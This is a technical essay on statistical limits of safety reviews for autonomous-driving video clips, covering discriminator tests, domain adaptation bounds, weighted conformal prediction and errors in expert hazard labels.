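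$$0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.5 = 0.50005.$$

Anyone would report this as chance. A discriminator that knows nothing scores 0.5, so spotting every single hazard improves the result by 0.00005.

Smaller differences are even harder to measure. If the hazard rates differ by 1 in 100,000, a classifier tested on equal numbers from each set can beat 50% accuracy by at most half of that, or 5 in a million. The standard error of chance accuracy, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab give as $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, falls to that size only with 10 billion held-out clips. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 60 billion.

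One could object that accuracy and AUC are wasteful measures here, because they bury the 100 interesting clips under a million ties. This is a fair objection, and it is the reason a higher cut-off can reveal a small subgroup. The perfect discriminator would flag 100 clips, all of them unreviewed. But suppose that experts have reviewed 3,000 clips and that hazards are equally likely to be in either set. All 100 flagged clips would then be unreviewed 74% of the time anyway, because so few clips are in the reviewed set. Even a perfect discriminator with the best cut-off couldn't show that the sets differ. (The developer should still have experts watch the 100 flagged clips, which would take less than two hours at a minute each.)

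Theory also supports using classifiers as tests. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their averages. A test based on the accuracy of a simple linear classifier needed more data than the best possible test, but only by a constant factor, which by their formulas is about 2.5 when the difference is small. In their setting, however, the whole distribution shifts, so every item carries a little evidence of the difference. If a hazard appears in only one clip in 10,000, the other 9,999 carry no evidence of it.

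### From matching features to matching hazard rates

Now suppose the developer somehow knows that the recorded features have the same distribution in both sets. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the shares of reviewed and unreviewed clips that have representation $x$. Among the clips with that representation, let $\eta_S(x)$ and $\eta_R(x)$ be the shares that are hazardous in the reviewed set and in the remainder. The difference in hazard rates is then

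$$h_R - h_S = \underbrace{\sum_x \eta_S(x)\,[Q(x)-P(x)]}_{\text{different mix of clips}} + \underbrace{\sum_x Q(x)\,[\eta_R(x)-\eta_S(x)]}_{\text{different hazards among similar clips}}.$$

The discriminator provides evidence only about whether the reviewed and unreviewed sets contain a similar mix of clips. If similar-looking clips are equally hazardous in both sets, the hazard rates can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the sets' feature distributions. Otherwise the rates can differ by any amount, even if the features match perfectly.

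A discriminator may fail to tell reviewed clips from unreviewed ones even when the unreviewed ones are more dangerous. This can happen because the representation leaves out the hazard. If it records only speed, weather and road type, a clip with a child between parked cars looks the same as one without. It can also happen because people chose the clips using information that the discriminator lacks. Suppose a company's legal department holds back from review all clips from drives on which somebody reported an incident. Those clips are probably more dangerous than average, but the reports are in another database, so the discriminator may not be able to distinguish them from the reviewed clips.

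A case from construction robotics shows that a representation can be least reliable for the items that a filter removes. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) studies robots that must detect kneeling or bending workers. The software finds people in images, estimates the positions of their joints and discards people whose joints it can't estimate well. Kneeling and bending workers made up about 2% of the people it kept. Judging by four other clues to posture, such as the shape of the box around a person, these workers passed the filter only 26% to 66% as often as others. If those ratios are right, kneeling and bending workers made up roughly 3% to 8% of people before filtering.

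Comparing the estimated joints of kept and rejected people couldn't show which postures the filter had removed, because the software couldn't reliably estimate the rejected people's joints. When Agarwal and colleagues added similar errors to the joints of people the software had estimated well, a similar share of them appeared to be kneeling or bending. The four other clues may also be wrong for people who are hard to see, and the team recommends checking a sample of both kept and rejected people by hand.

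Some hazards may be missing from the representation entirely. In simulated scenes, a person detector's detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for figures in poses taken from the site images than for the same figures standing upright. If a discriminator's only input is a list of detected road users, it has no information about a person the detector missed.

A developer could respond by giving the discriminator everything that the experts saw. If the hazard is a property of the recording, clips that look identical to the discriminator must then have the same label. This helps, but it makes the mix of clips much harder to compare, because no two full recordings are identical and a few thousand examples can't establish that two distributions over millions of pixels match. If the developer uses 32 broad categories instead, they can estimate the mix well, but each category contains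 both hazardous and harmless clips.

### The domain adaptation bound and its joint error

The theorem that Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz use to justify their method comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that move from one distribution to another. The full version by Ben-David and colleagues is the nearest thing to a proof of the four-step argument. Let $g$ be any classifier in a family $\mathcal{H}$, and let $e_P(g)$ and $e_Q(g)$ be its error rates on reviewed and unreviewed clips. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

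$$e_Q(g) \le e_P(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda,$$

where

$$\lambda = \min_{g' \in \mathcal{H}}\,[\,e_P(g') + e_Q(g')\,].$$

The divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ works like the H-divergence, but it compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree in each set. The square-root term allows for sampling error. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, or joint error, which the simplified bound included in $\beta$.

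The proof is short. Call the classifier with the lowest total error $g^*$.

- On the unreviewed clips, $g$ is wrong at most as often as $g^*$ is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
- They disagree on unreviewed clips at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on reviewed clips.
- On the reviewed clips, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, and the two errors of $g^*$ together make up $\lambda$.

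To apply this to a clean review, let $g$ be the classifier that calls every clip harmless. Its error is zero on the reviewed clips and equals the hazard rate, $h_R$, on the unreviewed clips. The bound then limits $h_R$ to the divergence, plus sampling error, plus $\lambda$. But the developer doesn't know $\lambda$. Since "always harmless" is in the family, $\lambda$ could be as large as $h_R$, in which case the bound is $h_R$ plus the other two terms and doesn't limit $h_R$ at all.

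The joint error is smaller than $h_R$ if some classifier in the family would recognise hazards in the remainder without raising many false alarms. Unlabelled clips can't show whether such a classifier exists, because a remainder with 100 hazards and one with 50,000 could have identical representations. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint error usually requires at least some labels from the target set, which here means reviewing some of the remainder.

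*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces the joint error, partly because it is usually intractable to compute, with a measure of how much the correct labels for the same input differ between the two sets. The new term is easier to interpret and resembles the "different hazards among similar clips" above, but measuring it also requires labels from both sets.

The developer could argue that experts apply one definition of hazard everywhere, so the correct labels can't differ. This is the covariate shift assumption, which says that the mix of clips may change but the chance that a clip with given features is hazardous stays the same. The assumption may well be reasonable if the representation is good. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift and a small divergence together do not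 guarantee success without a low joint error. A limited family of classifiers can fail to detect that one set contains extra clips of some kind, and those clips may be the hazardous ones.

### Learners that may refuse

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a newer approach to the problem that a weak test is too easy to pass. Its algorithm receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another. It must either produce a classifier with a guaranteed limit on its error in the new distribution or refuse, and it may refuse only if it detects a shift. An ordinary discriminator that scores at chance provides no such guarantee.

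This is probably the best repair of the four-step argument, but the guarantee still depends on the joint error $\lambda$. The error limit is some function of $\lambda$ plus a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the paper assumes that $\lambda$ is small, as is common in the field. The tolerance is also a problem for rare hazards. If one clip in 10,000 is hazardous, a classifier that labels every clip harmless has an error of 0.01%, so it can meet a guarantee of 1% error while missing every hazard.

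In a clean review, all the labels are the same, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this special case in a proof. If such an algorithm accepts when every training label is the same, then the average of every function in the class it considers must agree between the two distributions to within a small multiple of $\epsilon$. So the algorithm still has to compare the distributions to that accuracy.

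### Different cameras, same traffic

A high score is also a poor guide to hazards, because it can reflect differences in how the clips were recorded, such as video compression. Suppose the fleet switched to a sharper camera after recording the reviewed clips. The total variation distance between the two sets could then be 1, its maximum, even if the hazard rate stayed the same. Any bound that adds this distance could not rule out that every unreviewed clip is hazardous.

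A developer can avoid this by representing clips as the positions and speeds of road users instead of pixels. That removes many irrelevant differences, but it may also remove relevant ones, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. The developer has to decide which features matter for the hazard and can't determine this from the discriminator's score.

### Choosing clips until the discriminator fails

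A chance-level score is even weaker evidence that the unreviewed clips are safe if the developer chose clips to produce that score. Discriminative Active Learning chooses clips this way, adding those that look least like the ones already reviewed until the reviewed and unreviewed sets are hard to tell apart.

Suppose the representation records darkness and speed but not rain, and nobody has reviewed a rainy clip. The discriminator might still tell the reviewed clips from the unreviewed ones, because cars drive more slowly in the rain and the reviewed set would contain too few slow clips. The developer then adds slow clips from dry roads until the speeds match. The discriminator now scores at chance, but the reviewed set still contains no rain. Before the developer added those clips, the score was at least weak evidence about features outside the representation, because those features often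 affect the recorded ones. Choosing clips to match the recorded features hides those effects, so the score no longer reveals that rainy clips are missing.

Repeated testing makes this worse. A 5% significance level limits how often a test finds a difference that isn't there, but here the dangerous mistake is missing a real difference. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it misses it 20% of the time. A developer who runs ten independent tests and stops at the first chance score would get one with probability

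$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%,$$

even if the difference never shrank.

The developer could keep some features out of the selection and then test once on those features, with a new discriminator and clips not used in the selection. In the example, a test that included windscreen-wiper signals would probably reveal that rain was missing. The score can then help find gaps again, but it still doesn't give an upper limit on what remains.

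### What the score adds after a random draw

If the developer drew the reviewed clips at random, as in the running example, the reviewed and unreviewed clips come from the same distribution. A discriminator should then score near chance whether the pool contains no hazards or 100,000, so its score gives no information about the hazard rate. The upper bound of about 0.1% comes entirely from the random draw and the 3,000 harmless labels.

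The score can still help check that the sampling went as planned. Suppose a bug skipped all clips from one car in a fleet of 20, where every car recorded the same amount. The best discriminator would reach 52.5% accuracy, and with 3,000 held-out clips the test would detect the problem about 86% of the time. If the bug skipped one car in 100, the best accuracy would be 50.5%, and the test would detect the problem only about 14% of the time.

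Simple counts are often better than a discriminator for checking whether the reviewed clips were drawn correctly. A car that recorded 1% of the pool should supply about 30 of the 3,000 reviewed clips, and a correct draw would practically never leave it out. The developer should probably compare counts by car, date and city first, then use a discriminator to look for combinations that nobody thought to count.

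### Finding gaps and choosing the next reviews

A discriminator is more useful when it can tell reviewed and unreviewed clips apart. People can watch the clips it confidently classifies as unreviewed and look for what is different. They may find an irrelevant difference, such as a new camera, or a real gap in the reviewed set, such as roundabouts at night. A false lead takes only a few minutes of an expert's time, so it doesn't matter much that the differences aren't guaranteed to be real gaps. However, the discriminator can't find anything that is missing from both sets, such as snow if the fleet never recorded any.

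The developer can also use the scores to direct the next reviews and still get a valid bound. Suppose experts have already reviewed 3,000 clips selected by triggers and have time for 3,000 more. They could review 2,000 random clips from the 50,000 that look least like the reviewed set, and 1,000 random clips from the other 947,000. Every unreviewed clip then has a known chance of at least 0.106% of being selected. If the new reviews find no hazards, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 2,800 remain.

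This limit is weaker than the limit of roughly 1,000 from a uniform draw of 3,000, but the experts see far more of the unfamiliar clips. The limit also holds however bad the discriminator is, because the discriminator only determines how to divide the draw.

### Reweighting by the discriminator's odds

If the reviewed clips have the wrong mix, the developer can give more weight to the kinds that are too rare among them. The correct weight for a clip with representation $x$ is the density ratio, $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe how to estimate it with a discriminator. If $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated probability that a clip is unreviewed, the weight is proportional to the odds,

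$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}.$$

The estimated hazard rate of the unreviewed set is then a weighted average of the labels $y_i$:

$$\hat h_R = \frac{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose that 10% of 3,000 reviewed clips were recorded at night, compared with 30% of the unreviewed ones. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of reviewed and unreviewed clips would give a night clip a 75% chance of being unreviewed, so its weight is 3 (75/25). A day clip gets a 43.75% chance and a weight of 0.78. If experts found three hazards in the day clips and three in the night clips, the unweighted hazard rate is 0.2% and the weighted rate is 0.38%.

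The weights have a cost in precision. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 2,077, so the 3,000 labels are about as informative as 2,077 labels with the right mix. If the experts found no hazards, putting 2,077 into the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.14%, which is too low. The hazards could all be at night, where the experts reviewed only 300 clips. The rate could then be 1% at night and 0.3% overall, about twice the bound.

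Reweighting relies on the covariate shift assumption, since a reviewed night clip has to stand in for unreviewed ones. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of unreviewed clip has some chance of being in the reviewed set. If the reviewed set has no night-time roundabouts, for example, reweighting can't correct for their absence because there are no such clips to weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that without overlap, no learner that relies only on the labelled data can guarantee a low error.

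### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues developed the weights for conformal prediction, a way of attaching guarantees to a model's predictions. For driving clips, it could work like this:

1. Train a model to predict how likely a clip is to be hazardous.
2. Take reviewed clips that the model didn't train on, and score how badly each correct label fits the prediction.
3. Weight these scores by the discriminator's odds.
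4. Find the threshold that 90% of the weighted scores fall below. To be cautious, the method also includes the new clip, with its own weight and an infinite score.
5. For the new clip, output every label whose score is within the threshold. This may be "harmless", "hazardous" or both.

If the assumptions hold and the weights are correct, the output includes the correct label for at least 90% of unreviewed clips on average, however poor the model is.

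"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports an experiment on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise in which the mix of the test data was deliberately shifted. Ordinary conformal prediction reached only 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from a discriminator. The weighted results varied more between repetitions than results without a shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. One kind of discriminator sometimes gave an item a 100% probability of coming from the test set, which would have made its weight infinite, so the probabilities were limited to between 1% and 99%.

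These results are good, but the data had only five features, and the assumptions held because the team had created the shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires the developer to know the density ratio exactly or approximate it well, which is difficult with many features.

The guarantee holds on average across all clips, so a system could meet it while missing every hazard. If one clip in 10,000 is hazardous, always answering "harmless" is correct 99.99% of the time, which would meet even a 99.9% target. A guarantee for hazardous clips specifically would need reviewed hazards for calibration, and a review that found no hazards can't provide them.

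### Near-chance scores with enormous weights

Even when a discriminator performs near chance, some of the correct weights can be far from 1, so reweighting isn't necessarily safe. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example, which we translate here into clips. Suppose 1% of the unreviewed clips are of a kind that makes up only 1 in 100,000 reviewed clips. The best possible discriminator is only 50.5% accurate, but the correct weight for this kind of clip is about 1,000.

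Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the precision of weighted estimates depends on

$$K^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the difference between two distributions, one that grows with the squares of the weights. Dividing the number of labels by $K^2$ gives the effective sample size in the long run. In the example, $K^2$ is about 11, so 3,000 labels would be worth about 270.

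The developer would probably never notice, because there is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 reviewed clips belongs to the rare kind. All the observed weights would then be equal, and the usual formula would give an effective sample size of the full 3,000.

If $K^2$ is infinite, more data also help less than usual. Four times as many labels normally halve the error, but under one type of heavy-tailed weights that Pournaderi analyses, halving it can take eight times as many or more.

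Wang and Goel propose capping the weights while estimating them. This makes the results more stable but introduces a bias, which they estimate from the data and offset by aiming for slightly higher coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also raises the target coverage, but does so to give a guarantee that holds with high probability for the one calibration sample a developer has. The original guarantee is an average over many possible calibration samples.

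Both corrections suit predictions that are allowed to be wrong 10% of the time. In the example, capping the weights at 10 would leave a bias of about 1 percentage point. A developer aiming for 90% coverage could easily allow for that, but the bias would be 100 times as large as a hazard rate of one in 10,000.

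## Errors and disagreement in expert labels

The bounds from random samples assume that every expert label is correct. Experts do make mistakes, and they also disagree when nobody has made one. Suppose a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van and a reviewer labels the clip harmless. There are three likely explanations:

- The reviewer looked away or pressed the wrong key. This is a slip, and the same person might well get it right on another viewing.
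- A passing bus blocked the camera, so the recording doesn't show the cyclist.
- The reviewer saw the cyclist but thought the car had plenty of room. This is a difference of judgement about what counts as hazardous.

Reviewing the clip again can correct a careless mistake, footage from another camera may reveal a hidden cyclist, and a more exact definition of the hazard can reduce differences of judgement. The rate of disagreement between reviewers doesn't show which of these remedies a developer needs. It also leaves out hidden hazards almost entirely, because reviewers who can't see a cyclist will agree that there isn't one.

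### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers label the same 3,000 clips, each flags six as hazardous, and no clip is on both lists. They agree on 99.6% of the clips, yet they have never agreed that anything is a hazard. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from dealing out the same labels at random:

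$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

In the example, the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance are both about 0.4%, so alpha is about zero. If the two lists of six flagged clips had four in common, raw agreement would rise only to 99.9%, but alpha would rise to 0.67. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and more disagreement than chance would produce gives a negative value. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa work in much the same way.

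Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), human raters almost always agreed on whether an image showed a stop sign, with a kappa of 0.927. Kappa fell to 0.688 when they rated traffic density and to 0.325 when they rated visibility at an intersection.

Danger is also a matter of degree. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, used ratings from 48 drivers who had judged 1,376 road videos on a scale from very safe to very hazardous, and the ratings covered the entire scale. A yes-or-no label requires a cutoff on that scale, and two reviewers who see the same danger may choose different cutoffs.

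### How often labellers agree

Betschinske and Peters ran a simple emergency-braking system on drone recordings of traffic. Three labellers with a background in automotive engineering watched replays of 204 moments when the system would have braked. On a five-point scale, they rated whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed and whether the activation was correct, among other things. Depending on the question, all three gave the same answer for 69% to 73% of the activations, and alpha was between 0.64 and 0.71. Betschinske and Peters call values from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable and higher values strong, so these results are borderline. The labellers saw only outlines from above, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

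The labellers then saw how a set of rules had classified each activation and rated how strongly they agreed with the classification. Their answers were identical 76% of the time, the highest share for any question, but alpha was only 0.12. They strongly agreed with almost every classification, so random answers in the same proportions would have matched nearly as often.

Agreement was higher in a study where annotators did not have to spot the unusual object themselves. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to insert such objects into road scenes. Three annotators, who were aware of what each object was and where it was, listed every acceptable driving response. Their lists were identical for 78.51% of 1,768 images, with an alpha of 0.825. The remaining disagreements were therefore mostly about judgement. They were most common for road hazards such as potholes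 and oil spills, where the lists differed for 35.63% of images. Some annotators would have stayed in the lane and driven cautiously, while others would have steered around the hazard or stopped.

Agreement between labellers also depends on how many things they have to agree on. Seacrist and colleagues, in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, had two coders identify the causes of about 370 crashes from SHRP 2, the American study of everyday driving. The coders chose the same critical factor in 73% of crashes but the same complete list of contributing factors in only 24%. The second figure is low partly because the list had 36 possible factors. If two coders agreed on each factor 96% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all 36 in only 23% of crashes. The coders typically differed on a single factor.

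For *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five people compare a path planned by software with an expert's path through the same scene, and judge whether the software's path added a threat. Across 151 scenes, the three annotators who were researchers on the project agreed 79.31% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145. The other two were less consistent and had trouble imagining the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. The researchers may have been more consistent partly because they shared an understanding of what counted as an added threat, which outside experts would not have.

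Annotators in that study could also answer "Not Sure", and the comparison excluded those scenes. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring agreement, but a cautious developer making a safety claim would count unsure labels as hazards, as with unreadable files. If experts were unsure about 30 of the 3,000 clips and found the rest harmless, counting those 30 as hazards would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 1.4%.

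Labels can also depend on whether the reviewer knows how the clip ends. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, Vasileva (2026) showed three raters 820 five-second windows from 180 clips and asked whether they would issue a warning at that moment. Pairs of raters agreed 81.9% of the time. In 29% of 120 accident clips, most raters wanted to warn before the dataset's marked start of the hazard. In 9%, most raters did not want to warn at any moment they judged, even though the last was half a second before the accident. An expert who watched one of these clips to the end would call it hazardous. The definition therefore has to state whether reviewers should judge a situation by how it looked at the time or by what happened next.

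### What training can improve

The best evidence on training comes from Virginia Tech. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, asked three experienced raters to place near-crashes from SHRP 2 on a four-level scale. They used different events in each of four rounds:

| Round | Guidance | Events | All three agree | At least two agree |
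|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short level names only | 76 | 22% | 75% |
| 2 | Full written rules | 32 | 9% | 66% |
| 3 | Clearer rules and 17 worked examples | 32 | 25% | 94% |
| 4 | Same rules as round 3 | 100 | 32% | 85% |

The raters' notes from the first round show differences of judgement. In one event, another car turned across the driver's path at a wet intersection. One rater gave the event the lowest severity rating and wrote that the rain had no impact. Another gave it the highest, partly because of the weather. More careful viewing would not have settled the disagreement, so McClafferty and Walker wrote rules based on speed, time to collision and the vulnerability of the people involved.

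Agreement fell when the raters first used these rules, which they attributed to the effort of learning to estimate speeds and distances. It then improved with practice, clearer instructions and examples. The improvement over the second round is clear, but the increase from 22% in the first round to 32% could easily be chance, and one rater had changed in between. "At least two agree" is also a weak standard, because three people choosing at random among four equally likely levels would meet it 62.5% of the time.

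Training can't add information that the cameras didn't record. In the final round, the raters differed most over pedestrians, cyclists and reversing vehicles. McClafferty and Walker note that the cameras often have a limited view of such events and that radar data may be missing. Inconsistent ratings also matter to other studies that build on them. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), for instance, used manual severity ratings of 2,000 near-crashes to judge how well near-crashes can stand in for crashes.

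### Why agreement is not accuracy

Labellers who make the same mistakes will agree perfectly. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, found a clear example among computer models used to classify crashes as intersection-related or not from police reports. Three models based on the same language model agreed with each other 96% to 98% of the time, but only about 82% to 83% of their labels were correct.

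Even that accuracy was measured against an imperfect reference. The "correct" answer came from a coded field in the crash report, and four experienced crash analysts matched it in only 49% to 67% of a small sample. Either the analysts or the coded fields were often wrong, and we can't tell which from their rate of agreement.

To correct a hazard rate for labelling errors, a developer needs the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of hazardous clips they label correctly) and specificity (the share of harmless clips they label correctly). Estimating these requires either some clips whose true status is known or an assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related.

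### Missed hazards and the upper bound

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of hazards and raise no false alarms. If the hazard rate is $h$, they flag a random clip with probability $0.8h$. The 3,000 clean labels limit this probability to 0.1%, so

$$h \le \frac{0.1\%}{0.8} = 0.125\%.$$

The pool of a million clips could therefore contain about 1,250 hazards instead of 1,000. At a sensitivity of 50%, it could contain about 2,000. The bound is still useful if the errors are moderate, but the developer has to know how large they are.

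### False alarms and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Now suppose the reviewers flag nine of the 3,000 clips. The obvious estimate of the hazard rate is 0.3%, but some flags may be false alarms, and the reviewers may have missed other hazards. With sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, the expected share of flagged clips is

$$p = Se\,h + (1-Sp)(1-h).$$

Solving for $h$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

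$$\hat h = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

At a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, this is

$$\hat h = \frac{0.003 + 0.999 - 1}{0.8 + 0.999 - 1} = \frac{0.002}{0.799} \approx 0.25\%.$$

About three of the nine flagged clips are false alarms. The other six make up 80% of the hazards in the sample, so the sample contains about 7.5 hazards.

Small errors in the specificity have a large effect on this estimate:

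| Specificity | Expected false alarms | Estimated hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 0.36% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.25% |
| 99.8% | 6 | 0.13% |
| 99.7% | 9 | 0% |

If the specificity is even lower, the formula gives a negative hazard rate, usually because the assumed specificity is wrong or there were unusually few false alarms. The estimate also has a large sampling error. Even if the developer knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, nine flags in 3,000 clips would be compatible with a hazard rate from about 0.05% to 0.6%.

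False alarms are a bigger problem when hazards are rarer. If 1 in 10,000 clips shows a hazard, a million clips include 100 hazards. Reviewers who catch 80% of hazards and label 99.9% of harmless clips correctly would flag 80 of those hazards and about 1,000 harmless clips. Only about 7% of the flagged clips would show hazards.

A second opinion on each flagged clip removes most of the false alarms. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently of the first, only about one false alarm remains. But the second reviewer also rejects 16 of the 80 real hazards, which lowers the sensitivity of the review to 64%. A developer who adds this step needs to use that lower sensitivity in the correction.

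### Planted hazards

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to mix clips with known hazards into the review without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers find all 30 of 30 planted hazards, their sensitivity is not necessarily 100%. A sensitivity of 0.905 would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time, because

$$0.905^{30} \approx 0.05.$$

The test therefore shows only that sensitivity exceeds about 0.90. Finding 27 of 30 planted hazards would show only that it exceeds about 0.76. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 0.99 would require 299 planted hazards with no misses.

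The developer can't divide the 0.1% bound by 0.90 and still claim 95% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each limit, which lowers the limit on sensitivity to 0.88 and raises the final bound to about 0.14%.

Planted hazards can make reviewers look better than they are because somebody had to recognise each one beforehand. A collection of known hazards will contain plenty of pedestrians running into the road, but few hazards that people usually overlook. The developer should include difficult cases and report sensitivity separately for each kind of hazard. If reviewers find every planted car but only half of the planted cyclists, their overall sensitivity depends on how many of each the developer planted.

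### Rare hazards are easier to miss

Planting hazards also makes them more common than in the real pool, and people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips were hazardous, but 39.7% when 4% were. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The drivers' ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes barely changed, but they were more reluctant to report a hazard when hazards were rare.

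In a separate experiment, another group missed 36.6% of hazards when the hazard rate was 10% and 56.9% when it was 1%. Telling participants that people miss more hazards when hazards are rare, and asking them to avoid doing so, made no significant difference. Song and Wolfe analysed the same experiments and found that people who received feedback after every answer missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

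The participants were ordinary drivers who saw each scene only briefly and couldn't replay it, so these figures do not give the error rate of experts reviewing 20-second clips. Feedback also had a large effect. Without feedback after each clip, participants missed 26.6% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one and 23.6% when 50% did. Kosovicheva and colleagues did not find this difference significant, but Song and Wolfe's more detailed analysis found a small effect of hazard frequency.

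The direction of the effect alone should worry a developer, because sensitivity measured with planted hazards may be too high for the real review. Adding 30 planted hazards to 3,000 clips produces a hazard rate of about 1%, 100 times a natural rate of 1 in 10,000. If reviewers found only 43% of hazards, as participants did at the 1% rate, the bound from 3,000 clean clips would be 0.23%. Spreading the planted hazards over a much longer review would make the test more realistic but also more expensive.

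Experts also make errors in medical screening. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast cancer screening misses around 20% to 30% of cancers, and suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause about half of those misses. It also warns that specially chosen test cases do not measure a hospital's overall performance.

### Second reviews of harmless clips

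A second expert can also check clips that the first labelled harmless. The second expert should not see the first label, since it could influence their answer. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road images from Bangladesh, one annotator labelled each image and two reviewers then checked all the annotations. This probably corrected many errors, but the team could not report how often independent labellers would have agreed.

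A second review can find many doubtful cases. For *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of video warning systems, annotators checked 315 supposedly normal clips of driving, surveillance footage and homes. They removed any clip with even a marginal sign of a hazard, which excluded 18% and left 259. The rule was deliberately strict, so 18% is not an error rate, but it does show that whether a clip counts as harmless can depend on how cautious the second reviewer is.

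An elusion test, which checks a random sample of the clips a reviewer passed as harmless, gives little information about that reviewer's sensitivity when hazards are rare. If the first reviewer finds six hazards among 3,000 clips and a perfect second reviewer finds none in 600 of those passed as harmless, up to 13 hazards could remain. With 13 remaining, the first reviewer would have found only six of 19 hazards, a sensitivity of 32%.

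### Capture–recapture

If two experts independently review the same clips, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 hazards and the other finds 35, with 28 in common. The first reviewer found 28 of the second reviewer's 35 hazards, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. If 40 hazards are 80% of the total, the total is

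$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 35}{28} = 50.$$

Together the reviewers found 47 different hazards, and they probably both missed about three more. This estimate requires experts to have confirmed that every finding is a hazard, because false alarms would distort the overlap. It also assumes that the hazards one reviewer found were no easier for the other to find than the rest.

The assumption that all hazards are equally easy to find is often wrong, since some are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and two reviewers working independently each have a 90% chance of finding each of 50 obvious ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 subtle ones. On average, each finds 55, and 42.5 of these are found by both. Multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 71 hazards instead of 100. Each reviewer's estimated sensitivity is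 then 77%, when the true figure is 55%.

If the camera didn't capture some hazards, the error has no limit. The earlier reviewers would still have found 40 and 35 hazards, with 28 in common, whether the pool contained another 30 or another 3,000 that neither could see.

### Shared blind spots

Repeated review also looks more reliable than it is when reviewers tend to miss the same hazards. If three reviewers each find 80% of hazards and make independent errors, all three miss only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of hazards. But if 10% of hazards are invisible in the recordings and each reviewer independently finds 89% of the rest, each still finds about 80% overall, while all three miss about 10%, 12 times as many as the first calculation suggests. A fourth reviewer would hardly help, because nearly all the missed hazards are invisible in the recordings.

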